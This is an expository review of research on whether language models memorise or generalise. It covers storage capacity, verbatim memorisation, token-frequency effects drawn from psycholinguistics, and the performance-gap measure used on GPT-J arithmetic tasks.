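*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured capacity for facts instead of random tokens. The facts were about invented people, each with attributes such as a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Excluding the name, each person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits of information. The models used a modernised GPT-2 design with 1 million to 500 million parameters and were trained on short biographies in varied wordings. The researchers then calculated how many bits a model must store to predict the names and facts as well as it did, without counting the surrounding sentences.

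When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the most any model stored was about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training, the models could answer questions such as when a given person was born, so they had stored more than strings of text. When each person had only one fixed biography, the models stored nearly as many bits but could use hardly any of that knowledge to answer questions.

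*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but they measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted everything in the data, with far more repetition in training, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts. For questions about what a model knows, 2 bits is probably the better guide, or 1 bit for facts that appear about a hundred times in training.

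Other text in the corpus can reduce this capacity much further. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as many tokens of junk text, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage cut the loss at 100 appearances to a factor of 2, so the models could learn to prioritise some sources. How often a fact appears therefore affects both how well the model learns it and its share of the available capacity.

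### The arithmetic for 100 million parameters

A model with 100 million parameters, between the 70-million and 160-million Pythia models in size, can hold 360 million bits, or 45 megabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter. If it trains on 300 billion tokens, as those models did, that is 0.0012 bits per token.

How far the model's capacity falls short of its corpus depends on how much information a token carries. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a token chosen at random carries 15.6 bits. Real text is much more predictable, so we assume 3 bits per token remain once a good model has used every general pattern. The corpus then contains 900 billion bits, 2,500 times what the model can hold. If the model stores 2 bits per parameter, the ratio is 4,500. The argument from size is therefore right that the model cannot store its whole corpus, and no plausible change to these assumptions would alter that.

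The calculation covers the whole corpus, but benchmarks test very small parts of it. The table compares the same 360 million bits with some tasks that a model might handle by storing every answer separately. For the sums and products, each pair of numbers needs only one entry, regardless of order.

| What the model would store | Bits needed | Compared with 360 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Products of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99 | about 66,000 | 0.02% |
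| The correct verb form for 5,000 nouns with each of 1,000 verbs, at one bit each | 5 million | 1.4% |
| Sums of all pairs of four-digit numbers | about 570 million | 1.6 times as much |
| The whole corpus, at 3 bits per token | 900 billion | 2,500 times as much |

By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, the model could store the biographies of nearly four million people. A complete multiplication table up to 99 would take up almost none of its capacity. So if the model correctly answers every question on a test of two-digit multiplication, such as "24 times 18", we can't tell from its size whether it memorised the answers or learned a general method. The same is true of a grammar test with a few thousand sentences, and even of subject-verb agreement for a large vocabulary, provided the verb comes straight after the noun.

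A 100-million-parameter model is too small to store the answer to every four-digit addition problem. If it got nearly all of them right, it would have to be using something more compact than a list of answers, though this could still be a mixture of stored parts and a procedure. This argument from size is useful when a test samples from a set of questions too large for the model to store and the model does well across the whole set. Many tests of small models don't meet the first condition, and small models often fail the second.

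A model with room for a table has not necessarily stored one. The corpus would need to contain the answers often enough, and everything else in the corpus competes for the same space. Averages are a poor guide to how a model divides that space. If the 300 billion tokens are cut into 64-token passages, the average is 0.08 bits per passage, but the same total could hold almost two million passages in full and nothing from the others.

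Real models store text unevenly. In *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 9,723 medical questions and answers, then gave it the first 100 characters of each and counted how many of the following words it got right in a row. After ten passes through the data, the longest run was more than ten words, even though the average loss was still above 1. They warn that a small random sample will usually miss the most heavily memorised cases. Their model is larger than most in the table of model families. Fine-tuning also repeats a small dataset many times, so the amounts memorised don't carry over to pretraining.

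### Which passages come back word for word

Verbatim tests can show which passages a model has stored. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, in *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights*. They gave each model 32 tokens from each of 1,000 passages and compared the next 32 tokens it generated with the original continuation. They scored each output by the share of n-token runs in the original continuation that also occurred in the output, and counted a passage as memorised if the score was above 0.5.

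With n = 1, this definition is very loose. A model meets it by producing more than half of the right tokens in any order, which for ordinary prose may need little more than the right topic and some common words. By this measure, all the models ended up with 19% to 22% of passages memorised, with no clear difference between sizes. However, a count on a larger set found almost three times as many for the 12-billion-parameter model as for the 70-million one. Requiring longer runs of matching tokens separates the models better. With n = 5, the 6.9-billion model memorised about 3% of the passages and the 160-million model less than 1%. With n = 32, which requires an exact match, the researchers found memorised passages only in models of 1 billion parameters or more.

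Smaller models may still reproduce some text exactly. If a model did so for one passage in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain no such passages, but the whole Pile would contain a great many.

Passages that occurred more often in the corpus were more likely to count as memorised. The results for average token frequency come only from the 12-billion-parameter model and are harder to interpret. The score hardly changed with token frequency among memorised passages, but rose with it among the others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that token frequency is a secondary factor that helps when stronger ones are missing.

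This reading has two problems. The study sorted the passages by score before comparing the scores, and any relationship is harder to detect within a group whose scores all lie above 0.5. In the other group, common tokens match by chance. A model that was never trained on a passage full of "the" and "of" will still produce those words, so its score rises with token frequency even if it has memorised nothing. The study is good evidence that size and repetition matter, but weak evidence about token frequency in either direction.

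Counts from an existing corpus are also hard to interpret because text that appears often may also be easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the counts themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, in two versions. They trained one version on an ordinary corpus. For the other, they inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts, and chose at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

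Models memorised passages more strongly when the training data contained more copies, and the 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models. The researchers inserted passages from little-read books into the training data and left out similar passages, then used a test based on loss to tell the two groups apart. A score of 0.5 on this test is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus, the score was 0.54 for passages with one copy, 0.56 with four, 0.73 with sixteen and 0.996 with sixty-four.

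The same number of copies produced weaker memorisation in the larger corpus, so memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the corpus. It also depends on when the text appears in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not retained them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, it retained more than usual.

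Hubble also separates the frequency of a passage from the frequency of its tokens. Wei and colleagues assigned the copies at random, so passages with 256 copies should have, on average, words as common in the corpus as passages with none. The insertions are also too small a part of the corpus to change the frequency of ordinary words much. Sorting the passages by token frequency would therefore not distinguish those the models have memorised well from those absent from the training data.

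On some benchmarks, the models began to memorise inserted test questions after a single copy, but this did not reliably help them with other questions of the same kind. One benchmark, WinoGrande, has pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. The models did worse on the partners of questions they had memorised than on entirely new questions, as we would expect if they sometimes gave the stored answer to a question that only looked the same. Changing the format of a memorised question could also lower accuracy, and more copies could make the drop larger. The models still performed about as well as other open models of their size, so they had learned to generalise as well as memorising answers.

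A model can also reproduce a passage exactly without having stored it. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on web text, models with very small training sets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the share of these passages that models could complete fell, but it levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the share for passages outside the training set. The passages that models could still complete were predictable from general patterns in text.

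### Rare words and random strings

Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English text than it could hold. Among the passages it had memorised to some degree, those with rarer words had more memorised bits, even though the model gets more training on common words. Each passage's rarity score was the average of log(|D| / tf) over its words, where |D| is the size of the dataset and tf is the number of times the word occurs in it. The passage with the highest score was a line of Japanese in the English data. It ranked third for memorisation, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. Of the twenty most memorised passages, seventeen contained text in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew.

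Part of this follows from how the researchers measure memorisation. The reference model already predicts a passage of common English words well, so memorising it saves few bits. General patterns help little in predicting a stray line of Japanese, so memorising that can save more. But the model could also recite the line when given one token, and that result does not depend on the measure. The line was made up of some of the rarest tokens in the training data, and the researchers had removed duplicates, so repeated copies can't explain why the model stored it.

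Random strings test memorisation more directly, because a model can learn nothing from them except the strings themselves. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, 2024) trained Pythia models of 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and several Phi and Llama-2 models of 1.3 to 13 billion, on strings of up to 1,024 random letters. For about eight passes, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia learned which letters occurred but did no better than guessing among them. It then began to learn the letter at each position. Within 100 passes it could reproduce strings drawn from 13 or 26 letters, but not strings drawn from 2 or 4.

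In a string of 1,024 letters drawn from 26, each letter occurs about 39 times, while in a string drawn from 2 letters, each occurs about 512 times. The models took longer to memorise the strings in which each letter was more common, although those strings were easier to guess at first. The researchers found the same pattern when they kept all 26 letters and made "a" much more frequent than the rest, so the size of the alphabet was not the cause.

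A possible explanation is that a varied string gives the model better cues. In a two-letter string, "abba" occurs many times and can have many continuations, but a sequence of four letters drawn from 26 will usually occur only once. Álvarez Lucendo's master's thesis, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), develops this idea. He found conditions in which models memorised random sequences faster than natural language, and he argues that speed depends on how easily the model can find the tokens that single out the right continuation. A rare token can single it out alone. He cites earlier findings that models memorise nouns and numbers faster than other words, which would fit this explanation if those words identify the passages they occur in.

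This account is well supported only for artificial data. When Álvarez Lucendo changed the cues in natural text, he could not detect an effect, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain so many cues. He also points to two studies that found more predictable text more likely to be memorised exactly, the opposite of Speicher and colleagues' result. Speicher and colleagues trained on the same string up to 100 times, so their work shows that models can memorise such strings and how quickly, but does not measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

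Memorisation therefore has no fixed relationship with token frequency. It can increase with the rarity of the words, as in Morris and colleagues' English data, or depend on copies of a whole passage, as in Hubble. For facts, accuracy rises with the number of times the fact appears, but only up to a ceiling. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned their facts almost perfectly after 1,000 appearances if storing the data took no more than about 1.8 bits per parameter. Such a model could recall a fact that appeared 1,000 times as accurately as one that appeared a million times, and a plot of its accuracy against frequency would then be flat even though it had memorised every answer.

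## The argument from insensitivity to token frequency

A flat plot of accuracy against frequency can also be read the opposite way, as a sign that the model has learned a general rule and doesn't need stored answers. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, by Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind Hubble, gives an example that shows why this reading is attractive. If we learn that "gorp" is a singular noun, we accept "the gorp adds nothing" and reject "the gorp add nothing" without knowing what a gorp is. The agreement rule depends only on the noun's number, so it should not matter how often, if ever, we have heard the noun.

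Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A rule applies to every item of the right kind, whichever item it is.
2. So a model that applies a rule does equally well on rare and frequent items.
3. Memory for an item improves with the number of times the item occurred in training.
4. So a model that relies on stored items does worse on rare ones.
5. A model either relies on stored items or applies a rule.
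6. This model does equally well on rare and frequent items.
7. So it applies a rule, which means that it generalises.

The conclusion follows from steps 4, 5 and 6 alone. Steps 1 and 2 belong to a second argument in the other direction: the model does worse on rare items, so by step 2 it is not applying a rule, and by step 5 it must rely on stored items. Razeghi and colleagues reason this way about multiplication, expecting a model with proper arithmetic skills to do about as well on "24 times X" as on "23 times X", averaged over many values of X.

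We can accept one argument and reject the other. The first fails if a model can store rare items as reliably as frequent ones, and the second fails if a model can apply a rule and still do worse on rare items. But both need step 5, which is false as a general claim because Du, Mondorf and colleagues' addition model both memorised and generalised.

### Regular and irregular verbs

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, were using the first argument by 1990. Steven Pinker proposed that people produce regular past tenses, such as "walked", with a rule that adds "-ed", and retrieve irregular ones, such as "went", from memory. If so, people should produce common irregular forms faster than rare ones, but the frequency of a regular form should not affect how fast they produce it.

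Prasada, Pinker and Snyder tested this in 1990 by showing people a verb and timing how quickly they said its past tense. They compared verbs like "jump" and "boil", which are about equally common, although "jumped" is much more common than "boiled". People produced the two regular past tenses equally fast. With irregular verbs, they produced common past tenses faster than rare ones. The difference was 16 to 29 milliseconds in three experiments of this kind, according to *Rules or Associations in the Acquisition of Morphology?* by Ellis and Schmidt (1998).

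The researchers had to match the verbs for the frequency of the stem. Even on Pinker's account, a speaker must retrieve "jump" before adding "-ed", and this takes longer for a rare verb. The rule theory therefore allows stem frequency to have an effect, but predicts that when stems are equally familiar, it makes no difference how often each occurs with the ending. In arithmetic, the number 24 corresponds to the stem, and the pair 24 and 18 to the whole form. Researchers who argue from token frequency look for an effect of how common the parts are, whereas the original argument was about how common the combination is.

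The finding about regular verbs also depended on the task. In *Frequency Effects and the Representational Status of Regular Inflections*, Alegre and Gordon (1999) point out that people who have just read "jump" will add "-ed" to it, even if they have "jumped" stored as a whole word. They instead asked students to decide whether a string of letters was a word. One experiment used 68 regularly inflected words, such as "cleans" and "dancing". For each word, all the forms of its stem together occurred about 50 times per million words. Responses were about 32 milliseconds faster for each tenfold increase in the frequency of the inflected form itself, which suggests that people store some regular forms.

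The effect disappeared among words that occurred six times per million or less, about 3.8 on the Zipf scale. The test may not have been sensitive enough for such rare words, so Alegre and Gordon ran another experiment with 50 inflected words and 50 simple adjectives, such as "nimble" and "arrogant", all from this range. People have to store simple adjectives, since there is no rule for building them. People responded to the adjectives about 57 milliseconds faster for each tenfold increase in frequency, while the inflected words again showed no effect. The flat result for inflected words is good evidence because the same people, doing the same task, showed an effect for equally rare words that they must have stored.

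These results count against a strict choice between storage and rules. People seem to store common regular forms and build rare ones, and storing "jumped" does not stop anyone from adding "-ed" to a new verb. Alegre and Gordon therefore treat storage and generalisation as separate questions. A frequency effect is evidence that people store whole words, but researchers need new words to test how people extend a pattern. Even then, people may answer from memory. Asked for the past tense of the invented verb "spling", they often say "splang", by analogy with "sprang" and "rang".

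Other researchers doubt that a missing frequency effect is evidence for a rule. Bybee (1999) argues from experiments and sound changes that people store even regular forms. Ellis and Schmidt found that the effect can disappear with practice. They taught seven volunteers an invented language with names for 20 pictures. Half the names formed their plural with the prefix "bu-", and each of the others had its own prefix. Within each half, some plurals appeared five times as often as the others.

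Early in training, the volunteers did better on the frequent plurals, both regular and irregular. By the last four rounds, they had reached 100% accuracy on the regular plurals, so frequency no longer affected their accuracy on those, but it still did on the irregular ones. A simple neural network without explicit rules, trained on the same examples in the same order, behaved very similarly. Seven people is a small sample, but the network's behaviour is enough to show that this pattern does not require a rule.

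Ellis and Schmidt explain the pattern with the power law of practice, T = B × N^(−a), in which T is response time, N is the number of practice trials, and B and a are constants. If B is 1,000 milliseconds and a is 0.3 (invented values), going from 10 trials to 50 shortens response time by 192 milliseconds, while going from 1,000 to 5,000 shortens it by only 48. Every regular plural also gives practice with "bu-", so the regular forms reach the flatter part of the curve sooner.

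*The ubiquity of frequency effects in first language acquisition* (2015), a review by Ambridge, Kidd and colleagues, claims that frequency affects every area of children's language learning. It attributes apparent exceptions to researchers counting the wrong kind of frequency, using an insensitive test or failing to control for something else. The claim is hard to refute when contrary results can be explained away in so many ways, but some of the explanations are convincing. For example, an early study found no relation between how often children heard 14 English word parts and endings and the age at which they began to use them. But the age of first use depends partly on what children want to talk about. Later studies measured how often children used a form correctly when the sentence required it, and found frequency effects.

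Ambridge and colleagues accept that children might have innate abstract categories and still learn better from frequent examples, so they do not conclude that children lack rules. They think a frequency effect leaves open which learning mechanism produced it, whereas in the second argument the effect itself settles that question.

### The performance gap

Razeghi and colleagues devised a simple measure of frequency effects in language models. Choose one or more terms in a question, such as the first number in a multiplication. For each value of that number, count its occurrences in the training corpus and calculate the model's average accuracy on all questions that contain it. Then rank the values by frequency and compare the two ends:

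Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

Their multiplication test has 5,000 questions, which multiply each of 100 first numbers by every number from 1 to 50. The top and bottom tenths of the ranking therefore have ten numbers and 500 questions each. If the model scores 90% on the top tenth and 40% on the bottom tenth, the gap is 50 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use the middle 80% of the ranking.

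The same formula works for co-occurrence frequency. Razeghi and colleagues write Δ₁ when they rank questions by how often the first number occurs, Δ₁,₂ when they rank them by how often the two numbers occur near each other, and Δ₁,ᵧ when they rank them by how often the first number and the answer occur near each other. Only Δ₁ measures sensitivity to token frequency.

The researchers call a gap of zero "likely not sufficient to demonstrate a claim of reasoning capabilities", but think it may be a necessary condition. They also don't claim that frequency causes the gap, since something correlated with frequency could produce it. For instance, frequent numbers may tend to be small or round, which would make them easier to multiply by any method.

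Some of their own results show why a gap of zero is not sufficient. When GPT-J (6B) had to convert days to hours without any solved examples, it got one of 100 questions right. The gap was zero when the researchers ranked the questions by how often the number and the word "days" occurred together, and 10 points when they included the answer in the count. With only one correct answer, the gap can only be 0 or 10 points in either direction, depending on where that question falls in the ranking.

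The gap can also be zero when accuracy is close to 100%. GPT-J scored 76.5% on converting decades to years after two solved examples, with a gap of 39 points. After eight examples, it scored 99.6% and the gap was zero. Razeghi and colleagues think the model probably did generalise here, since it only had to add a zero to the end of the number, but they say they may have counted the wrong kind of frequency. The examples were part of the prompt and did not change the model's parameters, so the gap disappeared without any change in what the model had stored during training.

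### Three kinds of learner

The step-by-step argument allows for only two kinds of learner. Wei, Garrette and colleagues add a third in their study of subject-verb agreement. They trained their own versions of BERT for the study, comparable to the original 110-million-parameter model. All three kinds of learner have to choose between verb forms such as "adds" and "add".

The ideal rule learner always correctly identifies the subject and whether each word is singular or plural, and it matches the verb to the subject in number. The item-specific learner has no categories of singular and plural. It records which words have occurred together and chooses the verb form that has occurred with the noun. The noisy rule learner applies the same rule as the ideal one but sometimes misidentifies the subject or a word's number. For example, it may misclassify "run" as singular and so accept "the dog run",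 even though it applies the rule correctly.

| Learner | Rare words | Unseen combinations of familiar words | Source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule learner | As accurate as on frequent words | As accurate as on seen combinations | Makes none |
| Item-specific learner | Less accurate, as it has fewer records of them | Poor, as it has no record to use | Missing or misleading records |
| Noisy rule learner | Less accurate, as it identifies them less reliably | As accurate as on seen combinations, if the words are equally familiar | Wrong identification of a word or subject |

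Both the item-specific learner and the noisy rule learner do worse on rare words, so a frequency effect rules out only the ideal rule learner. Wei and colleagues regard that learner as largely theoretical. They tell the other two apart by testing combinations that never occurred in training, such as a familiar noun paired with a familiar verb.

The noisy rule learner should also choose the wrong verb form no more often than it misidentifies the subject or a word's number. If a model identified 98% of the words correctly but got 30% of the agreements wrong, noisy identification would not explain most of the errors.

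### A lookup table and a rule with the same scores

Comparing an item-specific learner with a noisy rule learner on multiplication shows how little a frequency effect reveals. All the numbers in this illustration are invented. Each operand (a number to be multiplied) has a frequency of 0.5 if it is rare and 2 if it is frequent.

The item-specific learner is a lookup table. If its operands have frequencies fa and fb, it answers correctly with probability

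P = 1 − exp(−c × fa × fb)

Suppose a product appears in the training corpus c × fa × fb times on average, and each appearance is independent of the others. Then the chance that it never appears is exp(−c × fa × fb). This is also the chance that the product is missing from a lookup table containing every product that appears in the corpus at least once and no others. The constant c is higher for a larger corpus or one with more arithmetic.

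The noisy rule learner always multiplies correctly. It identifies a rare operand with probability 0.47 and a frequent one with probability 0.99, and it gives the right answer only if it identifies both. Its accuracy on two rare operands is therefore 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.22.

| Learner | Two rare operands | One rare, one frequent | Two frequent operands | Gap by first operand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, c = 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
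| Lookup table, c = 1 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Lookup table, c = 20 | 0.993 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Noisy rule | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Lookup table, pairs not in the corpus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy rule, pairs not in the corpus | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

The last column compares frequent and rare first operands, averaging over rare and frequent second operands. At c = 1, the lookup table and the noisy rule both have a gap of 38 points. They also have the same scores as each other when both operands are rare and when both are frequent.

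The two learners do differ when only one operand is rare, but we could use this difference to tell them apart only if we knew the exact formula for each. A table whose accuracy rose slightly more slowly with the number of appearances could match the rule in all three columns. The pairs missing from the corpus separate the learners even if we don't know the formulas, because the table has no answers for them and the rule works as before.

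The lookup table's gap also depends on the amount of training. The gap between two rare operands and two frequent ones is about 4 points at c = 0.01, peaks at 78 points near c = 0.74, and falls to less than 1 point at c = 20. The table never learns to multiply, so the gap starts small only because the table has hardly any answers, and shrinks again as it acquires nearly all of them.

Comparing pairs that occurred in training with pairs that did not can also be misleading. At c = 1, about 78% of the pairs with two rare operands are missing from the corpus, compared with 2% of the pairs with two frequent ones. Suppose a quarter of the test questions have two rare operands, half have one and a quarter have none. The noisy rule learner would score 65% on the pairs that occurred in the corpus and 35% on those that did not, although it has stored no answers. The unseen pairs are harder for it because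 they contain more rare numbers. For a fair comparison, researchers have to match seen and unseen pairs for the frequency of each operand.

### From no frequency effect to generalisation

How strongly a flat result supports generalisation depends on a ratio:

probability of a flat result if the model uses a rule / probability of a flat result if it uses stored items

We learn almost nothing from the result if the ratio is near 1. For the lookup table at c = 20, the lower probability is almost 1, so the ratio can't be much above 1.

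This kind of saturation could realistically happen in language models, because even rare English words can occur far more often in a training corpus than the 1,000 times that Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to learn a fact. A test that compares words with 50,000 and 5 million occurrences may therefore include no words rare enough to reveal a dependence on memory. It could also miss the errors of a noisy rule learner, because Wei and colleagues found that their BERT models needed between 10 and 100 examples of a verb form to infer whether it was singular or plural.

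A frequency effect cannot appear when accuracy is close to 100%, and is unlikely to appear when accuracy is close to guessing. Guessing gives 50% in a grammar test with two options, so accuracy that stays at 52% across token frequencies is equivalent to GPT-J's near-zero score on converting days to hours.

A test can also show no gap because it is too small to detect one. In a test with 100 questions, each end of the frequency ranking has only ten. If the true accuracy is 50% at both ends, the measured gap will fall within about 44 points of zero 95% of the time. With 500 questions at each end, that range shrinks to about 6 points if the questions are independent. In Razeghi and colleagues' test they are not fully independent, because ten numbers account for all 500 questions at each end.

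Another difficulty is that a lookup table stores combinations, while the test counts single tokens. In the illustration, a product appears more often when its operands are frequent, so the two counts rise together, but they need not in a real corpus. Suppose all the multiplication in a corpus came from 100 copies of a complete table up to 99 times 99. Each entry would appear 100 times, however common its numbers were elsewhere. A model could store the whole table and show no effect of token frequency, so Δ₁ would be zero, as would any gap based on counts of the complete question and answer. To detect the stored table, researchers would have to remove some entries from the corpus before training, or test products that the table does not include.

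Tokenisation can also hide a dependence on stored items. If the tokeniser splits a rare plural noun into a stem and a common ending, a model could choose the verb from the ending alone, and its accuracy would not depend on the frequency of the whole noun. The model might be applying a general rule about endings, or it might have memorised a link between one particular ending and plural verbs. Similarly, if the tokeniser splits numbers into digits, a model could add rare numbers as accurately as common ones by using a stored table of the 100 possible sums of two digits and a procedure for carrying.

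Wei and colleagues avoided verbs that are split into several tokens, because their method could score only single tokens. Since they trained their own models, they could add any verb form to the vocabulary as a whole token. Each verb form's count then matches its token's count, but the model loses the separate "-s" that might have helped it with a rare verb. Their results may therefore overstate how much trouble a model would have with rare verbs if it received them in pieces.

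Even without these complications, similar items may help each other so much that their separate frequencies hardly matter, as with Ellis and Schmidt's shared prefix. Alegre and Gordon discuss Joseph Stemberger's network model of English verbs, which works this way. In the model, "walked" has so many links to other words ending in "-ed" that they outweigh any effect of its own frequency. The model therefore predicts no frequency effect for regular verbs, even though it has no rule for the past tense. If it did well on held-out verbs, it would generalise in the loosest sense but not in the strictest.

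### From a frequency effect to memorisation

The second argument fails because a noisy rule learner does worse on rare numbers even though it has stored no products. Such a model can reason and still have a gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers, contrary to what Razeghi and colleagues suggest.

We could keep the condition by counting identification as part of the ability. On that view, a model that confuses 23 with 24 has not fully learned to multiply. This is reasonable if we want to know how far to trust its answers. But it changes the question from whether the model has a general procedure to whether it is equally reliable on all inputs, which a model with a general procedure might not be.

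A model may also make errors on rare forms because it uses frequency information sensibly. Suppose the plural form of some verb is 20 times as common in the corpus as the singular form, and the model's evidence about the subject of a sentence favours the singular by 10 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the singular are the odds from the evidence multiplied by the odds from the corpus, which gives 10/1 × 1/20 = 1/2. The plural is twice as likely as the singular, so the model predicts the plural.

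In text like the training corpus, this choice would be right two times out of three. But a grammar test may use the singular and plural forms equally often, and because the model was trained on the corpus's frequencies, the same choice would cause extra errors on the rarer form. Uncertainty about numbers could have the same effect. If a model can't tell whether it has received 23 or 24, the more common number is the better guess, but guessing it every time raises accuracy on the common number and lowers it on the rare one.

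Children make similar errors. Ambridge and colleagues report that they often say "two mouse" but rarely "two foot". In the speech children hear, "mouse" is more common than "mice", while "feet" is more common than "foot". The frequency of "mice" alone would not explain these errors, because "mouse" competes with it. A performance gap based on one count for each item leaves out this competition.

Not every influence of a common form is sensible. "Combat" occurred 102 times as often as "combats" in the training data of Wei and colleagues' BERT models, partly because "combat" is also a noun. A sensible learner would disregard the noun uses when a sentence needs a verb. Preferring "combat" merely because of its total count would look more like item-specific learning. Wei and colleagues interpret their models' preference for common forms this way, since noisy identification does not account for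 it. But they leave open whether the common form overrides a rule the model has or the model has no rule in such cases.

A frequency effect is therefore weak evidence for memorisation unless researchers can rule out misidentified words and competition from common forms. If the effect follows the frequency of single tokens, it fits a noisy rule learner at least as well as a lookup table. A co-occurrence effect that remains after researchers match single-token frequencies is harder to explain with a rule. Prasada, Pinker and Snyder made this comparison with "jumped" and "boiled".

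### When a flat result would be strong evidence

A flat result would support generalisation strongly if a model that relied on stored items would probably have shown a frequency effect in the same test. To establish this, researchers would need to meet several conditions:

- The same model shows a clear frequency effect on items that it has to store, such as irregular past tenses or the capitals of small countries. These items should cover the same range of frequencies, as Alegre and Gordon's adjectives did.
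- Accuracy is well above guessing and well below 100%, and the test is large enough to exclude a gap as big as the one for stored items.
- The rarest items occur only a few times, or a few dozen times, in the text the model received in training.
- The counts come from that text and include both single tokens and combinations, because a model could have stored either.
- The correct answer is not usually the most common one, so a model can't score well by choosing common words.
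- The test includes combinations that never occurred in training, with parts as frequent as those of the seen combinations.

For "24 times 18", the last condition means removing the product from the corpus in every notation and in both orders, then comparing the model's accuracy on it with its accuracy on products of equally common numbers that stayed in. If accuracy also did not vary with the frequency of single tokens, that would show that the model identifies rare numbers as reliably as common ones.

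If a study can meet only one of these conditions, testing unseen combinations is the most useful, because a lookup table fails on them however often its entries occurred in training. A model might still use memory by estimating a missing product from stored products of nearby numbers, much as people form "splang" by analogy with "sprang". Researchers can make this harder by removing a whole block of neighbouring products from the training data and requiring exact answers.

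## Accuracy compared with counts in the training corpus

Removing an example such as "24 times 18" from a corpus and retraining the model takes a lot of computation, so researchers more often compare a trained model's accuracy with counts from its training text. In the best-known comparison, from 2022, Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-J (6B) and two GPT-Neo models (1.3B and 2.7B) on eleven numerical tasks and counted how often the numbers appeared in the Pile, the models' training corpus.

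### Eleven numerical tasks

Two of the tasks are the multiplication test from the previous section and an addition test with the same numbers. The first number in each problem is below 100 and among the 200 most frequent numbers in the Pile. In two more tasks, the symbol "#" replaces "times" or "plus", so the model has to infer the operation from solved examples in the prompt. The other seven tasks are conversions between units of time, such as minutes to seconds. Razeghi and colleagues put 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples in the prompt and averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

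The table shows some of GPT-J's results, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points. Each gap is the difference in accuracy between the most and least frequent tenths, ranked by the count in the column heading.

| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 20.6 | 30.8 |
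| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication with "#" | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Multiplication with "#" | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition with "#" | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| Addition with "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

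A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J got at least 77.6% of the products right for the ten most frequent first numbers and at most 22.4% for the ten least frequent. Its average accuracy of 35.9% doesn't describe either group well.

The gap is usually larger when the ranking uses both numbers, and larger again when it uses the first number and the answer. This pattern does not by itself show that a model has stored products, because a model without any could produce it too. When the ranking uses only the first number, the questions at each end include every value of the second number from 1 to 50, common or rare. A ranking by both numbers can put questions with two common numbers at the top and questions with two rare ones at the bottom. The invented noisy rule learner of the previous section had a gap of 38 points when questions were ranked by the first number, but 76 points between questions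 with two frequent numbers and questions with two rare ones. Including the answer in the ranking also tends to put questions with smaller numbers at the top, since common answers tend to be small and small products come from small numbers.

As the number of solved examples rose from 2 to 16, GPT-J's accuracy on addition and its gap by first number hardly changed, but its gap by first number and answer rose from 21.9 to 31.0 points. Razeghi and colleagues think that gaps which grow with the number of examples are a further sign that patterns in the training text guide the answers. In multiplication, most of the growth came as the model stopped getting nearly every problem wrong, which would widen the gap anyway. That can't explain the growth in addition, where accuracy was already 88%. GPT-J may have relied more on stored sums, or it may have tended to give answers that often occur near the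 first number.

The time conversions also show large gaps. With 16 examples, GPT-J converted minutes to seconds correctly 58.4% of the time, and the gap was 82.7 points when numbers were ranked by how often they occur near the word "minutes". These tests have at most 100 questions each, so each end of the ranking has ten or fewer, and the size of any one gap is unreliable. For weeks to days, the gap fell from 71 points with 8 examples to 22 with 16, although accuracy stayed at about 28%. Nearly all the gaps are in the same direction.

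### Gaps near 0% and 100%

A test's average accuracy limits how large its gap can be. If the average is A, the most frequent tenth of the questions can't contain more correct answers than the whole test, so the gap is at most 10 × A. Likewise, the least frequent tenth can't contain more errors than the whole test, so the gap is also at most 10 × (100% − A).

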